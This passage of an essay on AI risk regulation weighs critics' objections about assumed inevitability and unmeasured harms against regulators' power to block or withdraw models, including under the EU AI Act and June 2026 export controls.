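Some scholars object to risk regulation even when it becomes law. Migineishvili and colleagues summarise an argument by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and others that, under rules of this kind, officials treat the adoption of a technology as inevitable and consider only how to limit the damage. For the cyberattack model, officials would debate how long to test it and who should get it first, but they might never ask whether anyone should build it.

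The critics also argue that such rules miss harms that are hard to measure, especially harms to marginalised groups. Suppose officials approve a system because they expect it to bring £1 billion in benefits and £600 million in measurable damage. If it also does £500 million of damage that nobody has measured, such as making people afraid to claim benefits, the country ends up £100 million worse off.

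Benefits can be just as uncertain. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research on forest management in which AI helped officials understand large areas but offered little to field workers who already knew the land. Similarly, a model that finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital's software does little good if the hospital has nobody to fix them.

The main reply is that risk regulation can also keep a product off the market. Medicines regulators refuse to approve some drugs, the EU bans some uses of AI, and the European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a frontier model. A regulator with these powers does not have to assume that every product will go on sale.

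This is a good answer to the claim that risk regulation can only soften a technology's effects. It is less convincing about how such powers work in practice, because much depends on who has to prove what. A drug company must show that its medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the AI Act, a developer assesses its own frontier model and can release it without the Commission's approval, so officials would usually have to build a case against a model people were already using. The June 2026 export controls show how contentious that can be, since Anthropic's users lost a product they relied on and the government never published its evidence.
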